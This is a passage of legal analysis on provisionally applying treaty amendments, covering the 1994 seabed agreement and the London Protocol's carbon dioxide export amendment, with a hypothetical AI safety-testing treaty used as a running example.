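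Forteau did not dispute that a state could make a reservation, but thought its effect too uncertain for the Commission to settle without more practice. The Commission followed his suggestion of a clause that leaves the matter open, and added in the commentary that reservations are not excluded in principle. That was reasonable, but it does little to help a government that wants to exempt its military models. The parties would do better to state in their resolution which reservations they allow, if any.

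### Three groups of parties to one amended treaty

An amendment can divide a treaty's parties into three groups. Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties and requires safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An amendment lowers the threshold to 10^25 and enters into force once 75 parties have accepted it. On that day, 75 parties have accepted it, 15 apply it provisionally and 10 have refused to do either.

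Wood thought the commentary should probably address amendments, but the International Law Commission did not work through such a case. The effects of provisionally applying an amendment follow from rules the Commission does state. Provisional application can create duties between a state that applies a treaty provisionally and a state for which the treaty is already in force. The original treaty still governs relations with states that refused the amendment.

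| Pair of states | Threshold between them | If one of them moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 10^25 | A state that wants to leave must use the treaty's withdrawal rules |
| One accepted, one provisional | 10^25 | If the provisional state accepts, 10^25 stays and is fully in force between them; if it ends provisional application, 10^26 returns |
| Both provisional | 10^25 | If one accepts, 10^25 stays on a provisional basis; if one leaves, 10^26 returns |
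| One accepted, one refused | 10^26 | If the refusing state accepts or starts provisional application, 10^25 applies |
| One provisional, one refused | 10^26 | If the provisional state leaves, nothing changes; if the refusing state joins either group, 10^25 applies |
| Both refused | 10^26 | If only one changes its mind, 10^26 stays |

Whether one state can hold another responsible for a breach depends on which rule applies between the two. Suppose a developer in one of the 15 provisional states trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without testing it. The 75 accepting states and the other 14 provisional states can hold the developer's state responsible for failing to apply the new rule. The 10 refusing states cannot, because the model is below the old threshold. In practice a government would probably set one threshold for all its developers, so the refusing states would benefit from the stricter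 tests without having a right to demand them.

Parties can also agree that one state will provisionally apply only part of a treaty. The UN Secretariat describes a Pacific trade agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore ratified. Brunei applied it provisionally from 2006, except for the chapters on government procurement and trade in services.

Careless wording could remove the middle group. By default, provisional application between two states continues until the treaty enters into force between them. But some agreements, such as the Madrid Agreement on Protocol 14, end it for all states when the treaty itself enters into force. This did no harm with Protocol 14, because the protocol needed every party's acceptance to enter into force. In the example, the same wording would return the 15 provisional states to the old threshold on the day the amendment took effect for the other 75.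 The Arms Trade Treaty has safer wording, under which provisional application lasts until the treaty enters into force "for that State".

If a treaty has a waiting period after formal acceptance, such as Kyoto's ninety days, a state that accepts an amendment continues to apply it provisionally until the period ends. After that, its duties under the amendment may be the same, but it can no longer leave by simply giving notice.

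### Leaving by notice

Provisional application most often ends because the treaty enters into force. The parties can also set an end date, as those to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did when they provisionally applied parts of their 1996 document from 31 May to 15 December of that year. They can later extend that date, as the European Union and Britain did in February 2021 when they extended the provisional application of their trade agreement to the end of April.

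Under Guideline 9, paragraph 2, as under Article 25, a state can end its provisional application of a treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. For an amendment, the state gives notice that it does not intend to accept the amendment, and it remains a party to the original treaty. It must notify the states that apply the amendment provisionally or could do so, and all those that have given their final consent.

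This exit is awkward for a government that still hopes to join. For example, it may want to stop applying an amendment because the necessary legislation has failed, then try again after an election. Gómez-Robledo therefore proposed letting a state leave "irrespective of the reason". Sean Murphy, the American member, supported him in the International Law Commission's debate, arguing that Article 25 describes only one of several ways to end provisional application. Escobar Hernández thought that a unilateral exit suited a voluntary arrangement. Forteau objected that some limits, such as good faith, probably did exist.

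The final text is a compromise. Paragraph 2 keeps the wording of Article 25, and a new paragraph 3 lets a state invoke "other grounds" for ending provisional application, which it must specify in its notice. The International Law Commission expressly states that this covers a state that ends provisional application but still intends to join the treaty.

Long delay is probably another valid ground for ending provisional application. August Reinisch reminded the Commission that Waldock had proposed in 1962 to let states end provisional entry into force if full entry into force was "unreasonably delayed". In 1982 an arbitral tribunal in a dispute between Kuwait and the American Independent Oil Company read Article 25 as implying much the same. A state that had applied an amendment for eight years, with acceptances still far below the threshold, would have a good case for stopping.

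The requirement to give a ground does not restrict states much, because the Commission did not define which grounds are sufficient. A government with a weak reason can also use paragraph 2 and announce that it does not intend to accept the amendment, and Article 25 does not prevent it from changing its mind later. Parties can also drop the requirement, as in the 1995 fish stocks agreement, which only requires a state to notify the depositary that it intends to end provisional application.

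### Suspension against a state in breach

A state may want to stop applying an amendment towards a state that has broken it, but keep applying it towards the others. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows something similar for treaties in force, but only after a material breach, which is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Under a treaty with many parties, a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. The other parties can end the treaty for the state in breach, but only if they all agree. Any party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position.

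Gómez-Robledo noted that Article 60 presupposes a treaty in force, and he found no discussion of provisional application in the literature on it. He concluded that the article could still apply, since provisional application creates obligations that states must perform. He also suggested that the reasons for applying a provision early may be evidence that it is essential. If the parties to an AI treaty provisionally applied only the testing requirement, a state would find it hard to argue later that the requirement was minor.

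The Guide's commentary gives an injured state more options than Article 60, under which a single affected party to a multilateral treaty can only suspend the treaty's operation. After a material breach, the commentary allows a state to terminate or suspend provisional application towards the state in breach, continue it with the other states, and resume it once the breach is remedied.

Partial suspension works well for duties that states owe each other separately. A government could stop sending its test results to a state that conceals its own, and keep sending them to the rest. Partial suspension works badly for the duty to test, because a government cannot test a model for 88 states and leave it untested for one. Suspending that duty would either have very little effect or hurt states that had done nothing wrong.

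### Why there is no general notice period

Reinisch also asked when a notice takes effect, a question that Escobar Hernández and Lehto both thought deserved attention. In 1962, Waldock had suggested six months, so that withdrawal would be an "orderly process". Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires twelve months' notice to leave a treaty that allows withdrawal but has no withdrawal clause. The 1978 convention on the succession of states, which covers treaties when a new state replaces an old one, also requires twelve months' notice to end provisional application, unless the treaty sets a shorter period or the states agree otherwise. The 1947 protocol that provisionally applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required 60 days, as the Energy Charter Treaty later did.

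The International Law Commission nevertheless declined to set a notice period. It did not want to make Article 25 less flexible, found too little practice to support a general rule, and thought circumstances varied too much for a single period. In its view, ending provisional application of a treaty that has set up institutions calls for sufficient advance notice, while in other situations termination can take effect as soon as the notice arrives.

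Reinisch's examples show that negotiators often want a notice period, but they do not establish one as the default. The parties to the two trade and energy agreements wrote the periods in themselves, and the succession convention deals with the special position of newly independent states. According to the UN's handbook on treaties, which Gómez-Robledo quotes, governments can end provisional application "at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise". A state that wants to rely on a notice period should therefore make sure that the agreement contains one.

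### What survives

Under Guideline 9, paragraph 4, ending provisional application does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the states created by carrying it out, unless they have agreed otherwise. If a state ignored the testing requirement in March and ended provisional application in April, it would still be responsible for the breach in March.

The Commission adapted this rule from Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which covers the end of treaties in force. Galvão Teles supported the addition but asked for state practice to justify the analogy, and the final commentary cites none. The principle is still sound, because without it a state could escape a claim by ending provisional application.

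It is less clear how the rule applies to activities still in progress. Suppose a developer starts a large training run while its state provisionally applies the 10^25 threshold, and the state ends provisional application before the run finishes. If the amendment requires tests only before release, paragraph 4 may not help the other states, because the duty to test had not yet fallen due. They would have a better claim that the state must keep confidential any test results they had sent it, since that duty arose when it received them. The parties can settle both points in advance. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, generally protects investments made during provisional application for twenty years after a state ends it.

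### Whether easy exit makes the commitment weak

Under the default rules, a state could apply a stricter threshold while doing so was no burden, then stop applying it in the week that its leading company planned a larger training run. Its notice of termination might take effect as soon as it was received, and the state would keep all its rights under the original treaty. Other governments might reasonably hesitate to impose costs on their own companies in return for such a promise.

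Provisional application usually ends with entry into force rather than with a state withdrawing, which is somewhat reassuring. But the evidence comes largely from the UN's treaty register, which probably under-represents the failures. And a treaty between a few partners with shared commercial interests is a poor guide to how states would behave under a rule that restricted their strongest AI developers.

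Negotiators can correct much of this weakness by requiring a notice period and preserving rights and duties that have already arisen, but they do not always want to. Wood reported that Britain's replacement trade agreements often let either side end provisional application at short notice.

There is also a good reason to keep notice short, because some governments would refuse provisional application if a twelve-month notice period kept them bound after their parliaments had rejected the treaty. The exit in Article 25 goes back to the Dutch complaint about this problem. A clause that keeps the testing duty in force for training runs already under way would be easier to accept. It would stop a government from leaving to spare a particular model from testing, but leave its parliament free to reject the rule for future models.

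## The 1994 seabed agreement

On 16 November 1994, 111 states and the European Community began to apply an agreement on deep-seabed mining that was not yet in force. The agreement replaced much of Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which itself entered into force the same day. Nearly half of those states had not signed the agreement, and the United States applied it for years without ratifying it.

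### Why industrial states rejected Part XI

The Convention dates from 1982 and covers most uses of the sea. Part XI deals with the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, whose minerals it treats as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies were mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. To control the mining, Part XI created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, and gave it a mining company, the Enterprise.

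Developing countries supported these arrangements as a step towards a fairer world economy. Industrial states thought them bureaucratic and very expensive, and Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the Convention. The parties were to provide half the money for the Enterprise's first operations, according to the *Background Paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation* (1991), a restricted document from later talks. Private miners had to share technology with the Enterprise, and Part XI limited how much they could produce. A review conference could also adopt amendments that would bind every party once three quarters of them had ratified. In the Congressional Research Service's summary (2002), the United States objected that Part XI would deter mining, conflicted with free-market principles and did not assure access to the minerals.

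In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations on Part XI. They ran to 15 meetings over four years, according to the United Nations. Many governments had by then turned towards market economics. Commercial mining also looked remote, as the G-77, the developing countries' negotiating group, acknowledged in its draft *Agreement on the Establishment of an Interim Regime*. Developing countries also had a financial reason to compromise, because without the industrial states they would have had to pay for the Authority themselves.

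The talks gained a deadline on 16 November 1993, when Guyana became the 60th state to join the Convention. The Convention needed 60 parties to enter into force, and the United Nations' *Law of the Sea* (1993) announced that it would do so exactly one year later. Without a change by then, the Authority would start work under rules that most industrial states had rejected. Changing them afterwards would have been slow, since amendments to Part XI must pass the Authority's Council and Assembly and then be ratified by three quarters of the parties.

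### An amendment under another name

The negotiators could not use that amendment procedure in 1994 because the Council and Assembly did not exist yet. Instead, they wrote a second treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994. The *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires states to apply the Agreement and Part XI together "as a single instrument". If the two conflict, the Agreement prevails.

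The Agreement's annex repeatedly states that particular provisions of the Convention "shall not apply", although the title suggests that the Agreement only fills in details. These clauses removed the duty to finance a mine site for the Enterprise, the old rules on technology transfer, the production limits and most of the article on the review conference. The annex also changed how the Authority's 36-member Council votes. Groups such as the main consumers of the metals and the main investors in seabed mining now form separate chambers, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision of substance. The annex also reserved a Council seat for the United States, if it wants one, as the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force.

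*U.S. Provisional Application of the 1994 Deep Seabed Agreement*, an article by an American legal scholar, describes the Agreement as a treaty that "essentially amends" the seabed rules. The US State Department later used the same verb. The title of Turner's (2003) testimony, in *Accession to the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, refers to the Agreement "amending Part XI".

Changing a treaty through a second treaty could have left two sets of rules in operation for a long time. Article 4 limited that risk by providing that any state joining the Convention after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the Agreement as well, and that no state could accept the Agreement without the Convention. Only states that had joined the Convention earlier could remain outside the Agreement, and Article 5 offered them a simplified procedure, under which a state that signed became bound 12 months after the Agreement's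 adoption unless it notified the depositary otherwise. The United Nations' depositary record, *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, lists sixteen states that accepted in this way.

### How Article 7 brought states in

The Agreement was adopted less than four months before the Convention entered into force, which left most parliaments too little time to approve it. Article 7 therefore provided for provisional application from 16 November 1994. This covered any state that consented to the Agreement's adoption in the General Assembly, signed it, notified the depositary in writing that it consented to provisional application, or acceded to it.

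A state that had consented to the Agreement's adoption could still opt out of provisional application by notifying the depositary by 15 November that it would not apply the Agreement, or would do so only after a later signature or notice. A state that signed the Agreement could opt out when signing. Switzerland did not yet belong to the United Nations and so had no vote in the Assembly, but it joined the provisional application by signing in October.

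A vote for a General Assembly resolution does not normally commit a state to a treaty. Under Article 7, consenting to this agreement did, but that provision was in the text governments voted on, and they then had almost 16 weeks to opt out. This is a much firmer basis for an opt-out than complete silence, which Dire Tladi criticized in the International Law Commission.

The depositary recorded the result in its list of participants and in a notice of March 1995, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur le droit de la mer* (1994).

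| Position on 16 November 1994 | States |
|---|---|
| Applied the Agreement provisionally | 111, plus the European Community |
| Had notified the depositary that they would not | 6 (Cyprus, Iran, Jordan, Morocco, Romania, Saudi Arabia) |
| Had notified the depositary that they would decide later | 4 (Bulgaria, Cameroon, Mexico, Slovenia) |
| Had refused when they signed | 6 (Brazil, Denmark, Ireland, Portugal, Sweden, Uruguay) |
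| Had signed, but either refused or postponed the decision | 2 (Poland, Spain) |

Fifty of the 111 states applying the Agreement provisionally had neither signed it nor given their final consent to it. They were included because they had supported the text in July and had not opted out. An opt-in rule would have required each of them to send a document to New York by mid-November, and many would probably have missed that deadline.

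Most of the states that stayed out did not oppose the Agreement. Mexico had told the General Assembly it was satisfied with the outcome of the talks, according to the meeting record. But in November it made its participation conditional on a further notice, and the depositary's list shows none before Mexico acceded in 2003. Italy refused to take part when it signed in July but changed its mind two days before the deadline. Poland, Cameroon, Slovenia, Bulgaria and Cyprus began to apply the Agreement before it entered into force.

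Paragraph 2 of Article 7 required states to apply the Agreement in accordance with their national laws and regulations. This limit probably reassured governments that had not yet consulted their parliaments. Austria declared that it understood the paragraph to give it access to the Authority's bodies until its parliament had approved the two treaties.

Under paragraph 3, provisional application would end when the Agreement entered into force, or on 16 November 1998 if too few of the states with a stake in seabed mining had accepted it by then. Industrial states therefore could not benefit from the improved rules indefinitely while delaying ratification.

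### The condition in Article 6

Under Article 6, the Agreement needed 40 acceptances to enter into force. At least seven had to come from the 1982 conference's list of states with early investments in seabed mining, and at least five of those seven had to be developed states. The Agreement was meant to bring in governments with money and technology, so 40 acceptances from other states would have achieved little.

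This condition determined when the Agreement entered into force. The depositary's list shows that 40 states had accepted by the autumn of 1995, but Germany and Italy were then the only developed investors among them. France followed in April 1996 and Japan on 20 June. The Netherlands became the fifth developed investor to accept on 28 June, and the Agreement entered into force 30 days later, on 28 July 1996. This was exactly two years after its adoption, whereas the Doha Amendment took eight years. The Agreement now has at least 155 parties. The United Nations lists 153, and the Dutch government's treaty database adds Kyrgyzstan, which joined in 2025, and Cambodia, which joined in 2026.

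### Older parties that never accepted the change

The International Seabed Authority (1998) reported that in August 1998, after the Agreement had entered into force, 37 states that had joined the Convention before July 1994 had still not accepted the Agreement. A year later the number was 36. Many of these states, such as Egypt and Sudan, had applied the Agreement provisionally, but provisional application ended for all states on 28 July 1996. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, these states could have insisted on the original Part XI.

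In practice, the 37 states followed the new rules. An organization cannot easily run two Councils with different voting systems, and the Authority ran only one. It elected the Council from the groups of states that the Agreement had created, and the members for 1999 included seven of the 37: Brazil, Cameroon, Costa Rica, Egypt, Indonesia, Sudan and Tunisia. Brazil took a seat even though it had refused provisional application when it signed. A state that takes a seat under the new rules can hardly argue later that they do not apply to it, but the arrangement depended on cooperation and could easily have broken down if one of the 37 had objected.

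### Provisional membership of the Authority

Like the Madrid Agreement on Protocol 14, Article 7 ended provisional application for all states at once. States already party to the Convention remained members of the Authority, since every party to the Convention is a member. States that had joined neither the Convention nor the 1994 Agreement, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Russia, would have lost their place in the Authority on the day the 1994 Agreement entered into force.

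The annex therefore let them stay as provisional members. Until 16 November 1996, they needed only to notify the depositary. After that, the Council could extend their membership by up to two years if it was satisfied that the state was making good-faith efforts to join both treaties. Provisional members had the same rights and obligations as other members. They contributed to the budget and could sponsor applications to explore the seabed. But an exploration contract would end if the sponsoring state's provisional membership lapsed before the state became a party, which gave any state with a mining company a strong reason to ratify.

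Several governments indicated to the Authority that they wished to remain provisional members but failed to send the depositary the required notice. The Assembly let them take part in the August 1996 session anyway. At the same session, the Council decided that any state that requested an extension before the next session would remain a member until the Council had considered its request. It also asked for information on each state's efforts to join, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement by the Acting President of the Council Concerning Provisional Membership* (1996).

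By February 1997, fourteen states and the European Community had applied to extend their provisional membership of the International Seabed Authority. Their letters, in the Authority's *Requests for Extension of Provisional Membership* (1997), vary a good deal in how much they explain. Switzerland said that its government would send the Convention to parliament early in 1997 and that approval and ratification would take at least another year. Russia reported that a draft law was already before its parliament. Belarus and Qatar gave no reasons, yet both were still provisional members in August 1998, so the good-faith test does not seem to have been demanding.

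The final date had more effect. Ten of the 15 applicants joined both treaties before 16 November 1998. Belgium and Poland joined on 13 November, three days before their membership would have lapsed, and Nepal, also a provisional member, had joined on 2 November. Most of these states would probably have ratified eventually, but the timing suggests that some of them ratified earlier because of the date.

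Provisional membership did not give every government enough time to get its parliament's approval. Eight states lost it on 16 November 1998, according to the International Seabed Authority (1999): Bangladesh, Belarus, Canada, Qatar, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Ukraine ratified eight months later, and Bangladesh, Qatar, Canada, Belarus and Switzerland followed between 2001 and 2009. The other two, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, have never joined.

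### The United States

The United States had more influence on the Agreement than almost any other country, since the changes answered its main complaints. The Clinton administration said the changes corrected the objectionable parts of Part XI. It signed the day after adoption and planned to send the Convention to the Senate in October 1994. Meanwhile, it applied the Agreement on the basis of its signature, and American lawyers debated whether a president could make such a commitment without the Senate.

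The Senate did not act, and the United States remained a provisional member after July 1996. In March 1998 the Authority's Assembly elected it to a four-year Council term beginning in January 1999, although its membership was due to expire six weeks before then. In August 1998 its representative told the Assembly that the country remained "committed to the Law of the Sea Convention" and described the government's efforts to get early action from the Senate. Its membership ended in November. In August 1999 the Assembly gave the American and Canadian seats on the Council to Italy and Australia (United Nations, 1999).

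The American position also caused trouble for the Authority's finances. The regular UN budget funded the Authority until the end of 1997, after which the Authority's members did. The United States owed $1,175,975 for 1998, a quarter of the budget, and had not paid by late August, according to the United Nations' *International Seabed Authority, in Two-Week Session, Makes Progress* (1998). All 11 provisional members together owed nearly a third. The annex required the Authority to end a state's provisional membership if it did not pay, but also made the state's obligations subject to the state's own annual budget appropriations, so an unpaid bill was arguably not a breach. Expecting to lose these members, the Authority cut its 1999 meetings to a single three-week session. It calculated that if all 11 left, Japan would become the largest contributor.

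Later attempts by the United States to join also failed. In 2003 the State Department asked the Senate to approve both treaties, and a report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee included the text of a resolution that would have given the Senate's consent. The depositary's list still shows that the United States has signed the 1994 agreement but not ratified it.

The United States took part in the Authority for four years, helped to run it and then left, while the rules it had asked for continued to apply to the remaining members. Other states still gained something from their concessions, because the same changes led Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and eventually Canada to join. But provisional application did not help overcome the obstacle in the Senate.

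### Which conditions were unusual

Agreement was urgent because, without it, rules that important states had already rejected would have come into operation on 16 November 1994. Few amendments face such a deadline, since most change rules that are already in operation and that continue if the parties do nothing. Negotiators of other treaties can copy the final date in Article 7 and the time limit on provisional membership, but they cannot easily create the same urgency.

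The broad agreement behind the text is easier to reproduce, though it took four years of consultations. The agreement also relaxed obligations. The states that had held out for 12 years wanted the amendment because it spared them the cost of the Enterprise and gave them more control over decisions, and developing countries accepted it to get those states to join. An amendment to tighten AI safety rules would reverse these incentives, because the states with the most advanced developers would bear most of the new burden.

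Provisional application also required very little of private companies. When Russia began to apply the Agreement in January 1995, it cited expert opinion that industrial mining was at least ten to fifteen years away. In August 1998 the President of the Council still described it as "far away". The Authority did not finish its first reading of the draft exploration regulations until August 1999, nine months after the last provisional membership had ended. It had approved exploration plans for seven early investors in 1997 but could not issue their contracts until the regulations were ready. During provisional application, most governments' practical duties were to attend meetings and, from 1998, to pay a share of a budget of less than $5 million.

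Of the three conditions, that one is the least common in a treaty that regulates an active industry. The United States could apply the Agreement for four years without ordering any company to change what it was doing. A government that provisionally applied a lower training-compute threshold would have to require its developers to run additional tests almost at once, and would need the legal power to enforce this.

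## Amendments applied only by states that opt in

The seabed agreement applied provisionally to states that had supported its adoption, unless they opted out. In 2019 the parties to the London Protocol, a global treaty on dumping waste at sea, instead let states opt in to provisional application of an amendment adopted ten years earlier by filing a declaration. Thirteen states had done so by January 2026, when the amendment still had fewer than half of the acceptances it needed to enter into force.

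### The ban on exporting carbon dioxide

The London Protocol of 1996 prohibits dumping any waste at sea unless an annex lists it as permitted. Its definition of dumping includes storing waste under the seabed, so the Protocol ruled out offshore carbon capture and storage (CCS), in which companies capture carbon dioxide from industrial plants and inject it into deep rock. According to Bankes's *Provisional Application of an Amendment to the London Protocol*, most observers regarded this as an accident, because the parties were not thinking about CCS when they adopted the treaty.

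In 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide to the annex. The carbon dioxide must be nearly pure and go into rock under the seabed, and nobody may add other waste to it for disposal. Changes to the annex are adopted by tacit acceptance, which means they bind each party within 100 days unless it objects, so this amendment quickly took effect for all parties.

Article 6 was still an obstacle because it prohibits exporting waste to other countries for dumping. A state could now store carbon dioxide under its own seabed but could not send it to a neighbour whose rock was better suited to storage. On 30 October 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports. This time the amendment changed an article of the treaty, so two thirds of the parties had to accept it.

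The number of acceptances needed for the amendment to enter into force has grown since 2009. The Protocol had 37 parties then, according to *From barrier to enabler*, an overview by the Zero Emissions Platform, which advises the EU on carbon capture. About 25 acceptances would therefore have been enough. By late 2025 the amendment needed acceptances from 37 of 55 parties, according to Dixon's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). Every few states that join the treaty without accepting the amendment raise the number needed. Requiring a fixed number of acceptances would have avoided this.

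### The 2019 resolution

In 2011 the International Energy Agency set out six ways around the delay in the amendment's entry into force. The parties could, for example, adopt an agreed interpretation of Article 6, suspend that article between particular states, or apply the amendment provisionally. They chose provisional application in 2019, when only Norway, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Iran, Finland and Estonia had accepted the amendment.

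Norway and the Netherlands proposed the resolution in August 2019. They argued that it would let states agree to cross-border transport without breaking the treaty, and that it needed little extra paperwork because the parties had already written technical guidelines for storage. Having guidelines that were already years old was an advantage, since governments that apply a new rule early often have to work out the details as they go.

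Bankes describes a lengthy debate at the October meeting. Some delegations wanted to prioritize cutting emissions at source. Greenpeace International and another environmental group, the Advisory Committee on Protection of the Sea, pointed to the duty under the law of the sea not to transfer pollution from one area to another. The most contentious proposal would have limited the resolution to emissions "that cannot be prevented otherwise". Bankes suspects its supporters partly wanted to create so much uncertainty that no company could rely on the exception. A drafting group rejected the proposal, partly because it would have changed the scope of the resolution, and instead added wording about the parties' existing duties to reduce emissions.

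The meeting adopted Resolution LP.5(14) on 11 October 2019, apparently by consensus. It lets parties that have deposited a declaration apply the amendment provisionally, and it urges all parties to accept the amendment. It also states that doing so provisionally sets no precedent for other amendments under the London treaties.

The drafting group added a further paragraph affirming that exports under the provisionally applied amendment "will not be in breach of article 6 as in force". Bankes attributes this to an abundance of caution, but the paragraph probably also prevents other parties from objecting to such exports. Suppose Denmark sends carbon dioxide to Norway, and Canada has neither accepted the amendment nor made a declaration. The original Article 6, which bans exports to any country for dumping, still governs relations between Denmark and Canada. Canada could argue that Denmark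 had broken a duty it owed to every party, even though the shipment did not go near Canadian waters. By joining the consensus, Canada and the other parties gave up that argument. States that have joined the Protocol since 2019 took no part in the decision, so the assurance is slightly less secure against them.

### The second step: a bilateral arrangement

Before a state that has made its declaration can start exporting, the amended Article 6 requires the countries concerned to have an "agreement or arrangement" that settles which of them is responsible for which permits. If the receiving country does not belong to the Protocol, the arrangement must also ensure that the exporting state still meets its duties to protect the marine environment. The states must then notify the treaty's depositary, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency.

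The arrangement itself can be modest. The *Arrangement on Cross-Border Transportation of CO2* between the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities of Denmark and its German counterpart has only five short sections. The Danish Energy Agency issues the Danish permits, while in Germany each federal state is responsible within its own borders. The two ministries plan to meet once a year, and either can end the arrangement with three months' notice, normally without affecting activities already under way.

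The text also states that it creates no rights or obligations under international law. The treaty requires such a document, but the words "or arrangement" leave room for a non-binding one. The binding duties, such as the conditions for storage, come from the Protocol, and the arrangement records how the two governments will divide the administrative work. A non-binding text is easier to conclude, but neither country can hold the other to it if, for example, an authority stops processing permits.

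The Zero Emissions Platform lists eleven arrangements that states had notified by October 2025, although Dixon counts ten. Norway is a partner in seven of the eleven. The others link Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. The order of the steps seems flexible, since Norway and France date their arrangement to June 2025 but France began provisional application only in October. The Zero Emissions Platform adds that there may be other arrangements the IMO has not heard about. If so, the notification duty works less well than it should, because other parties depend on these notices to know who is exporting and which authority is responsible.

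### Who has opted in

The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol* show how each state combined acceptance with provisional application.

| Party | Accepted the amendment | Provisional application from |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 29 July 2011 | 16 June 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 29 November 2011 | 1 September 2022 |
| Netherlands | 13 November 2014 | 4 November 2020 |
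| Iran | 23 November 2016 | None |
| Finland | 9 October 2017 | 10 June 2025 |
| Estonia | 7 February 2019 | None |
| Sweden | 23 November 2020 | 29 September 2022 |
| Denmark | 27 January 2022 | 1 January 2022 |
| South Korea | 12 April 2022 | 12 April 2022 |
| Belgium | 13 September 2022 | 13 September 2022 |
| Switzerland | 3 January 2024 | 1 January 2024 |
| Australia | 28 October 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
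| Croatia | 13 May 2025 | None |
| Spain | 25 June 2025 | 25 June 2025 |
| France | 27 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Japan | 16 December 2025 | 19 January 2026 |

The resolution does not require a state to accept the amendment before applying it, but all thirteen states that apply it provisionally have accepted it. Denmark began applying it 26 days before accepting it, and Switzerland two days before. Four states did both on the same day, and the other seven accepted it first.

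These states therefore used provisional application to avoid waiting for other countries' acceptances. None of them used it for long before completing its own approval process, so the London Protocol is a limited guide to how states would handle urgent amendments. It provides good evidence that a group of states that have finished their domestic procedures can apply an amendment without waiting for the rest, but hardly any that governments will apply a new rule while their parliaments are still considering it.

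Acceptance without a declaration has little practical effect for now. Iran accepted the amendment in 2016, but the old export ban still binds it. States seem to make the declaration when they have a use for it. Finland began provisional application almost eight years after accepting the amendment, in the same month it concluded its arrangement with Norway.

States can also choose which territories to include. The United Kingdom's acceptance covers ten overseas territories and Crown dependencies, but its provisional application covers only Guernsey, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man. Denmark left out Greenland and the Faroe Islands altogether.

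Germany may be next. It told the autumn 2025 meeting that it was preparing to bring the amendment into its national law, and in March 2026 its parliament approved both the amendment and the 2019 resolution. The Zero Emissions Platform expected Germany to notify the IMO around the time of the next annual meeting, in October 2026. In August 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 16 acceptances, none of them German. With Germany the total would be 17, and the amendment would still need 20 more to enter into force.

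The resolution has still had practical results. Northern Lights, a project that stores carbon dioxide under the Norwegian seabed, was operating by late 2025. IEAGHG, a carbon capture research programme for which Dixon attends the meetings, credits provisional application with making the project possible. IEAGHG has an interest in the technology's success, but without the resolution a party to the Protocol could not lawfully have exported carbon dioxide to the site.

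### Lifting a ban and imposing a limit

The London amendment is permissive, because it allows carbon dioxide exports that the treaty prohibits. If Belgium wants to export carbon dioxide and Norway wants to store it, they get the full benefit of the amendment even if no other state ever applies it. Bankes adds that every state involved in a project has to agree to the arrangement for it, which perhaps makes it easier to accept that the amendment applies to some parties and not to others. A leak could still affect a neighbour that had not agreed to the project, though Bankes considers leakage unlikely.

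A restrictive amendment adds a limit or a duty. A state that applies one early takes on the burden immediately, but much of the benefit depends on what other states do. Two restrictive climate-related amendments also let states opt in to early application.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to cut their production and use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are strong greenhouse gases used mainly in cooling equipment. Under Article V of the amendment, any party may declare that it will provisionally apply some or all of the new limits, together with the matching reporting duties, until the amendment enters into force for it. As under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state's provisional application can therefore continue after the amendment has entered into force for others.

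Most parties needed Article V less than the London parties needed their resolution, because the Kigali Amendment required only 20 acceptances. It entered into force as planned on 1 January 2019, the same day the first limits for developed countries began.

The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, did not enter into force until its commitment period was almost over. In their 2012 decision, the Kyoto parties recognized that states could apply it provisionally and asked those that did so to notify the depositary. Parties that did not apply it provisionally were still to carry out their commitments from 1 January 2013, in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes. A government could thus start work on its new emission limit without making a formal declaration that might raise constitutional questions at home. But this gave other states less to rely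 on, because a commitment that depends on each country's domestic processes is hard to enforce.

The two kinds of amendment also raise different legal problems. A state that applies a permissive amendment may be doing something the old rule forbids, so it needs some assurance from the parties that have not joined, which the London resolution gave. This problem rarely arises with a restrictive amendment. A country does not violate anyone's rights by cutting its HFCs faster than the original treaty requires, or by testing AI models that fall below the old training-compute threshold. Other states cannot easily stop it, but they can decline to apply the amendment themselves, and their companies may gain as a result.

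A restrictive amendment can still be useful before everyone joins. A tonne of HFCs that one country does not emit is a tonne less in the atmosphere, and a safety test may catch a dangerous model even if other countries do not test theirs. The benefit of early action depends on how easily the activity can move to a country outside the arrangement and how large a share of it the participating states control.

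### The geoengineering amendment

In 2013 the London Protocol's parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interventions in the ocean to counter climate change. The amendment would prohibit the activities it covers except for research, which would need a permit after an assessment. At present it covers only ocean fertilisation, in which operators add nutrients to the water so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide.

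Nine states had accepted it by autumn 2025, and it also needs 37 acceptances. IEAGHG's *50 years of the London Convention* reports that in 2023 a legal working group was considering whether the parties could apply this amendment provisionally too, to bring in controls sooner. The 2025 meeting was still calling for more acceptances and set up a group to draft a resolution on how the Protocol applies to geoengineering.

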